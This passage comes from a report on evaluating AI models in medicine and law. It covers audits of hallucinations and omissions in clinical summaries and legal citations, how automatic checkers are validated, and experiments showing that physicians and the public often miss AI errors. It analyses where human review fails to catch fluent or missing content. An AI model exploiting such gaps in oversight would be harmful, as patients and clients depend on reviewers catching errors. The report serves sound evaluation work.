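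Changing one part at a time can miss how the parts affect each other. The best prompt depended on the model in the stroke study, and the value of retrieval depended on the model in Kim and colleagues' study. Two models, two prompts and retrieval on or off make eight combinations, and a hospital choosing between them can test all eight on the same cases. Ten options for each part would make far too many combinations to test, so testers would have to concentrate on those they might use.

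### Which changes should trigger a new test

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommended listing in advance the changes that require new validation. The experiments make it possible to draft such a list for the hospital assistant and to choose tests that fit each change, so that a small edit doesn't require a full re-evaluation.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full set of cases, question by question; the prompt; the benefit of retrieval; every confidence or conformal threshold |
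| Temperature or numerical precision | Conformal thresholds and confidence figures; repeated runs of high-risk cases |
| Server software or hardware | Repeated runs under normal load, especially for answers close to a release threshold |
| Instructions in the prompt | Unsafe requests and ordinary ones, with several runs of each |
| Search tool or document collection | Whether the right passages appear; accuracy with and without retrieval |
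| Calculator, database or data format | Recorded cases with current, old, missing and wrongly formatted values |
| New department or type of user | New cases from that setting, and fresh calibration on them |

The list works only for changes that the hospital knows about. To catch the others, the hospital can run a fixed set of, say, 200 questions every week and after any unexplained complaint. A check of this size can detect a serious deterioration but not a slight one. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% means ten more wrong answers, which staff would probably notice. A fall to 94% means only two more, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The hospital should include extra questions on doses and other high-risk subjects, where even one new error justifies an investigation.

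## Audits that compare outputs with their sources

Benchmarks and controlled experiments mostly score answers against an answer key. In daily use there is no key, but there is usually a source, such as a guideline, a patient's record or a court judgment. An audit compares a sample of a tool's outputs with their sources, statement by statement. This gives an error rate, broken down by type, for the kind of text the tool produces in practice.

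### What makes an output checkable

The simplest way for integrators to make outputs easier to check is to cite a specific passage for each claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* warns that a list of sources is not the same as traceability, which requires a link between each claim and its support. A word-for-word quotation is even more useful, because a program can search the document for it.

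When a model summarizes a patient's record, the software can link each detail in the summary to the entry it came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* applied this method to the records of patients with heart failure. In a small pilot, doctors who relied on the linked summaries tended to review charts more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy.

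Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. Once someone has tested a kidney-function calculator, a doctor using it has to check only the age, sex, weight and creatinine value that went into it.

The software can also make the model fill in fixed fields, such as "allergies" or "current dose", and write "not mentioned" where the source has no information. A reader is more likely to notice an empty field than a sentence missing from a paragraph.

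### Four questions about a cited answer

A person who checks a cited answer needs to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether the source itself is right, and whether the answer leaves out anything important. These checks require different kinds of work.

| Question | How to check | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the document and search it for the quotation | A program with a complete database |
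| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the meaning of the sentence with that of the passage | A person or a language model |
| Is the source itself right? | Check its date, its status and whether it applies to this case | A program for dates and editions, an expert for the rest |
| Was anything important left out? | Read the source and look for what the answer lacks | An expert, or a program with a list of required items |

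According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, ordinary citations often show only whether the source exists. In law, a real and relevant judgment may still come from the wrong jurisdiction or be out of date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that testers should judge each important claim against both the legal authority the tool offered and the authority it omitted.

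*Shall be machined*, by Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues, gives an example from the energy industry of an answer that passes some of these checks and fails others. A worker on an oil platform asks what they "should" do with forged piston surfaces. The company's rulebook states that all surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined", and that raw forged surfaces "are not permitted". The model replies that the surfaces "should be machined to meet the requirement". In this rulebook "shall" marks an obligation and "should" only a recommendation, so a contractor who reads this answer might skip the machining. The researchers suspect that the model picked up "should" from the question.

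Suppose the assistant also linked to the rulebook, quoted the first rule word for word, and concluded that machining is recommended.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the link | Passes, because the document exists |
| Search the document for the quotation | Passes, because the words are there |
| Compare the conclusion with the quoted rule | Fails, if the checker knows what "shall" means in this rulebook |
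| Confirm that the rule is current and covers these pistons | Passes here, but would fail if a later edition had changed the rule |
| Read the rest of the passage | Fails, because the answer leaves out the ban on raw forged surfaces |

The output passes both checks that a simple program can do. A reader must know the company's vocabulary to catch the error, and a general-purpose language model might well treat "shall" and "should" as equivalent. A clinical guideline that uses "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" for weak ones could cause the same mistake.

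### Audits of clinical summaries

Summaries are well suited to audits because everything in them should come from one consultation or record. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, run mostly to compare different instructions to GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product.

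Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
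|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two error rates are hard to compare because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% were, compared with 17% of omissions), but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

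Fixed fields alone did not prevent omissions. In the first experiment that used them, the 25 notes had 61 major omissions. The researchers kept the fields and, over several rounds, added rules such as including every important negative finding and preserving quantities. The last version had no major omissions. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing made the notes worse. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a version that wrote the note directly.

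These results come from mock consultations, and the researchers refined their instructions on the same small set of consultations, so the best versions may do worse on new patients. The researchers report that the model's best notes compared favourably with an earlier study's figures for notes written by people. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

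An audit of real emergency visits found much higher figures, also with models that are now old. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise doctors' notes on 100 randomly chosen visits in San Francisco. Two emergency doctors reviewed each summary. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant and 10% misstated a fact, while 33% had no errors. Only 10% of GPT-3.5's summaries were free of errors.

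The test itself caused some of the hallucinations. The researchers used notes with identifying details blacked out, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations GPT-4 had filled in one of these gaps. One of the 15 was the most dangerous error in the audit, a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. A tool that read complete notes would have had no such gaps to fill. But 11 other hallucinations described follow-up appointments with specialists that the notes did not mention, and these could also happen with complete notes. Most errors were minor, with an average score for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7.

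The hallucination rates in the two audits, 1.47% and 42%, are closer than they look. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one is

**1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ = 35%**

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread must come from whether studies measure the rate per claim, per sentence or per document, so a hospital comparing two products should first find out which unit each rate uses. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a tool on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients.

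### A summary tool inside a hospital record system

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who audited a tool built into the record system of Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. They collected 706 summaries from a system of seven hospitals and built an automatic checker that split each summary into small factual claims. They developed the checker on 30 summaries, validated it on five and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

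Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight facts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The figure counts facts flagged by the checker, and doctors reviewed the checker's judgements on only five summaries, too few to represent seven hospitals. They agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on nine. If the checker errs at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all its mistakes are false alarms, to about 15%, if they are all missed errors. The tool's error rate is probably too high for doctors to use its summaries unchecked, but the evidence is too limited to justify reporting that rate to two decimal places.

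The tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. This is a reason to look for omissions, but it does not measure them, because hospital notes often repeat each other and a good summary of a long record might need only a few. To find the omission rate, someone would have to read the unused notes and decide what belonged in the summary.

The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs. Only 37.9% of the pairs matched in meaning, so an audit needs more than one summary per patient.

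Omissions were also more common than hallucinations in a 2026 study of stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. Single models had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A system in which several model-based agents worked on each case lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%.

### Citations in medical answers

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested citations with a procedure called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on two medical websites and an online forum, and five leading models of early 2024 answered them with links to sources. Software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 split each answer into statements and judged whether any of the pages supported each statement.

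Models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of their links worked. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The scoring was lenient because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for a different statement.

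All five models are out of date, so these rates describe only older systems. Newer systems may still give working links that don't support their statements, because retrieval gives a model real documents to cite but doesn't ensure that it describes them correctly. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, from September 2026, still treats the lack of a check on each claim as a weakness of retrieval, and proposes checking and correcting answers one fact at a time.

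### Legal research tools

Suppliers of legal research tools have promised reliable citations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and two products from LexisNexis's rival Thomson Reuters. They published their plan and questions in advance so that they could not pick questions to suit a result. They typed in each question by hand and checked the answers against the law.

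An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. A correct answer without a citation counted as incomplete. By these definitions, the three products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

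In an evaluation, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by applying a legal test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, which was real and had not been overruled but described the old test. A lawyer who checked that the cited case existed and mentioned the test, but not whether the test was still law, would have missed the error.

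Magesh and colleagues observe that the advertising was true only in that the links led to real documents. Their rates are not estimates for everyday legal work, because about a third of the questions concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and another tenth contained a false assumption. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates the products' 2025 successors, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' current version of CoCounsel. No comparable independent test of these successors appears to be public, so a law firm would need to run its own.

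*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more recent figures for a general chatbot. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. Around 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference, so these rates exclude real cases cited for arguments they do not support.

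The rise after 2024 may be related to which cases the models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, whereas later models cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. This fits the earlier result about facts that appear only once in the training text, though the study did not test that explanation. Obscure cases also take longer to find, which makes the documents more work to check.

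### Automatic checkers and how to validate them

Having two doctors read every sentence is too slow for routine use, so many audits now use a language model instead. A program splits the output into claims and finds the relevant source text, and the model checks whether the text supports each claim. HLTH (2026) describes VeriFact, a Stanford University system that does this using a patient's own record. The model also makes mistakes, so an audit that relies on it needs evidence of its error rate.

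Researchers usually first compare the judge with experts. For SourceCheckup, three doctors examined 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average. Wu and colleagues also included 100 pairs from a competing model, Claude, to test whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers.

When errors are rare, overall agreement can be high even if a checker finds none of them. If 12% of claims were unsupported, a checker that approved every claim would agree with doctors 88% of the time. Testers therefore also need to measure recall, the share of real errors that the checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. If about 35 of the 295 claims in the Epic validation were unsupported, the nine disagreements mean that the checker could have missed anywhere from none to about a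 quarter of those 35.

Liu and colleagues measured the recall and precision of citation checkers. They took excerpts from briefs written before 2022, inserted errors into half of them, and added some false case descriptions written by language models. The checkers could search the web and a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, so for every 100 errors it would find 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%, so it would find 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. A court clerk with time to investigate false alarms might prefer GPT-5, while a busy lawyer might prefer Claude Code.

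Recall also depends on the type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Gaps in free databases also caused some false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that a lookup in the free database did not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. As the title of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) suggests, a reported hallucination rate depends partly on how complete the checker's database is.

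A checker that has the full source can judge most claims correctly and still miss some unsupported ones. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the complete text of recent New York appeal decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The best models judged up to 97% of the claims correctly. They were better at detecting claims that the decision contradicted than claims it did not address, and were worst at detecting plausible references to cases it never cited. To reject such a reference, a checker has to establish that the case is cited nowhere in the decision. A language model wrote the claims, so real errors may be easier or harder to spot.

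Precision falls when errors become rarer, even if the checker does not change. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it raises 180 correct flags and 40 false ones. If only 20 are unsupported, it raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. Test collections usually contain far more errors than real documents, so users should expect a larger share of false alarms than the published precision implies.

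A hospital can correct for these mistakes by having clinicians read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims. Suppose the checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and clinicians find errors in 80% of the flagged sample and 2% of the unflagged sample. That implies about 800 errors among the flagged claims and 180 among the other 9,000, for an estimated error rate of 9.8% and an estimated recall of 82% for the checker. The samples should come from the hospital's own documents because, as *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) notes, how well general-purpose detectors work on clinical conversations is uncertain. The checker need not be large or expensive, since small programs did at least as well as language models on some texts in the claim-filtering experiments described earlier.

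### Errors that the source cannot reveal

Comparing an output with its source does not detect errors in the source itself. If a nurse recorded the wrong weight, a summary that repeats it will pass the audit, and so will a dose calculated from it. Reviewers can catch some of these errors by comparing entries with each other, for instance a weight of 27 kg with last month's 72 kg. Others are found only when someone asks the patient.

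Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and missing information has no citation for a reviewer to click on. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes. Reviewers can read that much for an audit of a few hundred cases but not for every patient.

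For routine use, a list of required items is more practical. The heart-failure summaries mentioned earlier answered a fixed list of questions about each patient, so a program can report which questions have no answer. This check catches only omissions that somebody anticipated. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a related approach for lawyers, with software that flags possible omissions and unsupported claims for a person to review.

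Users may not check an output even when they can. Some family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* judged answers partly by gut feeling, and checking references gave doctors a sense of security. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in a pilot at the New York hospital group, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

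## Experiments with users: whether people catch the errors

An audit estimates how often a tool is wrong, but the harm also depends on what users do with the wrong answers. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working. The people who provide the oversight also make errors. Researchers can measure their error rate by giving people advice known to be right or wrong and counting how often they accept it. This estimates the second factor in the harm formula.

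### Accepting and rejecting advice

Users over-rely on a tool when they accept its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. Automation bias leads to over-reliance. It can also make people miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of omission. Under-reliance often begins with false alarms, after which people stop paying attention to the tool.

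Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted all four combinations. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from an assistant called CORA and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the physician made a final choice. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

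| | Took the advice | Did not take the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 (under-reliance) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 17 (over-reliance) | 31 |

The physicians followed correct advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time, so they could partly tell the two apart. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. If the physicians had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time, so they lost more right answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with similar results. Physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them.

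The physicians caught fewer of CORA's errors than the rise in accuracy suggests. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of these, the physician was also wrong at first and remained wrong. In another 17, the physician gave up a right answer. In total, 61 of CORA's 92 errors (66%) ended in a wrong decision.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two fail on different cases. Here the physicians' unaided error rate was 48% on the questions that CORA got wrong and 27% on the others, so their errors overlapped with CORA's. A hospital that assumed its doctors' errors were independent of the tool's would overestimate how many of the tool's mistakes the doctors would catch.

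### Chatbots and members of the public

The physicians who used CORA received a finished answer to a fixed question. In ordinary use, people have to describe the problem themselves, so more can go wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

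The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
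| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did much worse than the chatbots alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Participants often left out details that the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. This helps to explain why the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than alone. Participants also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly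 better, at 39%. At most about half of the participants whose model named a relevant condition can have included one in their answer.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while participants who used it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

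All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead to better results with real users. A ward doctor knows which symptoms matter, and a hospital assistant takes much of its information from the patient's record, so the model should receive more of the relevant information, but the doctor still has to choose among several plausible suggestions.

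### Professionals given wrong advice

Some researchers plant errors in a model's advice to measure how the errors affect professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

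Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on those was about 28 points.

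The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Their diagnoses were less accurate when the AI gave wrong recommendations than when they worked without AI.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were standard categories with no supporting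 argument, so people can defer to a machine even without an explanation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), more experienced pathologists relied less on AI predictions, but the researchers warn that they may also underuse accurate ones.

### Showing uncertainty

One proposed remedy is to show users how uncertain the model is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 US adults who did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

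One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Right answers |
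|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each reasoning step did not, but participants who saw them clicked on links just over half as often as the group with no uncertainty information and searched the web about a quarter less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The single score had no clear effect on agreement or overall checking, but both it and the step scores made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, and participants in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

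The scores came from the model without separate calibration, and better-calibrated scores might have worked better. The questions were also hard, which limited how much checking could help. One participant reported verifying answers carefully on the web and being very confident in the result, but got only half right.

Nobody has time to check every statement in a long answer. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens*, a tool that ranks the doubtful details in a long answer, describes what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen participants aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and, for the other, labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per answer.

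U-Lens clearly helped participants choose which statements to check. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 when they had the sentence labels. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, reported less mental effort, and wrote better notes for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained uncertain. Their judgements of the checked statements were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

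Six of the 18 participants worried that moving between marked details fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. These effects would matter most for omissions, because they leave no doubtful words to mark.

### Displays that changed decisions

In one trial, physicians made better decisions when they saw accuracy information alongside an LLM's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage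 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The treatment group saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them. Other models could probably detect these errors, whereas several models may share a mistake that arises naturally.

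In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and left the errors in GPT-4's advice uncorrected. Step-by-step explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

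The study's other figures give this conclusion only limited support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step explanations, and in 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the format had no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. The list of five diagnoses appears to have been the riskiest format, since radiologists matched its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases when that suggestion was wrong.

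Citations can mislead users. Chanda and colleagues examined cases in which a physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. A cited passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this was so.

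These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more inclined to see support in a passage. Still, the result weakens the assumption that adding sources to an answer is enough to make people check it.

How much an interface helps can also depend on the type of error. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI advice to report illegal online content. An interface designed to help them weigh the evidence reduced the loss of accuracy most when the advice was nearly right. It did not reduce excessive removals when the advice was too broad.

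### Is human review a sound safeguard?

Some researchers believe better displays and training can make human review dependable. The traffic-light trial and experience with dictation support this view. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who review their own dictation can easily recognise many of these errors because they know what they said. This fits earlier research, summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

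The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored 14 points lower when the advice contained errors, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines narrower training, which teaches users to recognise the types of question a model tends to get wrong. Earlier work on one task had found that this did not make people and models more accurate together. The new study found that the teaching worked on a different measure, designed to capture whether people recognised when to avoid the model, though a doctor who correctly distrusts an answer may still not know the right one.

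Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The physicians who used CORA all committed to an answer first but still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

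Sceptics argue that human review fails when errors are rare and fluently written. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. None of the trials described here tests this, because errors were common in all of them. In Pakistan, half the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who received planted errors. Half the answers were wrong in the uncertainty experiment, as were one in eight of CORA's.

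People may therefore catch fewer errors on a ward where one answer in 50 is wrong. Testing this directly would take 5,000 cases to see how people respond to 100 wrong answers. If each case took 12.5 minutes, the time limit in the Pakistani trial, physicians would spend more than 1,000 hours on the test.

The evidence on fluency is less direct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly influenced how people evaluated answers, and could hide factual errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. The radiologists in Dratsch's study deferred to categories presented without any prose, so fluency can't be the only cause of automation bias.

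Sceptics who doubt that people catch errors have a stronger case when the errors are omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who reviewed clinical notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Invented details can be easier to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed them, and the least experienced left them in.

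The evidence for human review is therefore strongest where errors are frequent and the reviewer can quickly compare the output with something they know. In the blood-thinner example, a hospital could reasonably expect a doctor to notice a creatinine value with last month's date beside it, but it would have little evidence that the same doctor would notice a missing exception in an otherwise correct paragraph.

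### Short tasks and invented cases

Most of these experiments used written cases in a single session, and the participants knew they were in a study. They may have checked more carefully because researchers were recording their answers, or less carefully because no patient could come to harm. Participants also lacked some of the usual ways to catch an error. Chanda and colleagues told their physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, whereas a ward doctor can ask a pharmacist or examine the patient again. But a ward doctor also has to deal with interruptions and other waiting patients.

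The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. All three differ between an experiment and a hospital, so a hospital should not treat the 66% figure for CORA as the probability that its own doctors will act on wrong advice. The experiments are more useful for comparing two displays under the same conditions, particularly when participants are assigned to a display at random.

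Short sessions also can't measure how reliance changes over months of use. A physician who finds several errors in six cases has good reason to keep checking, but one who has received 200 correct answers in a row may have stopped checking.

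## Field trials in working clinics

A field trial puts a tool into clinics that are treating patients and compares the care there with care given without the tool. The result combines all three factors of the harm formula with any good the tool does. Three 2025 studies in Kenya and Nigeria measured success differently and reached different results. Reviewers who read clinical records saw clear improvements, but researchers who followed up the patients, or had physicians examine them, found little or no change.

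### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, decide on diagnosis and treatment for most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the officers' notes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda built the tool and what happened when half its clinicians received it.

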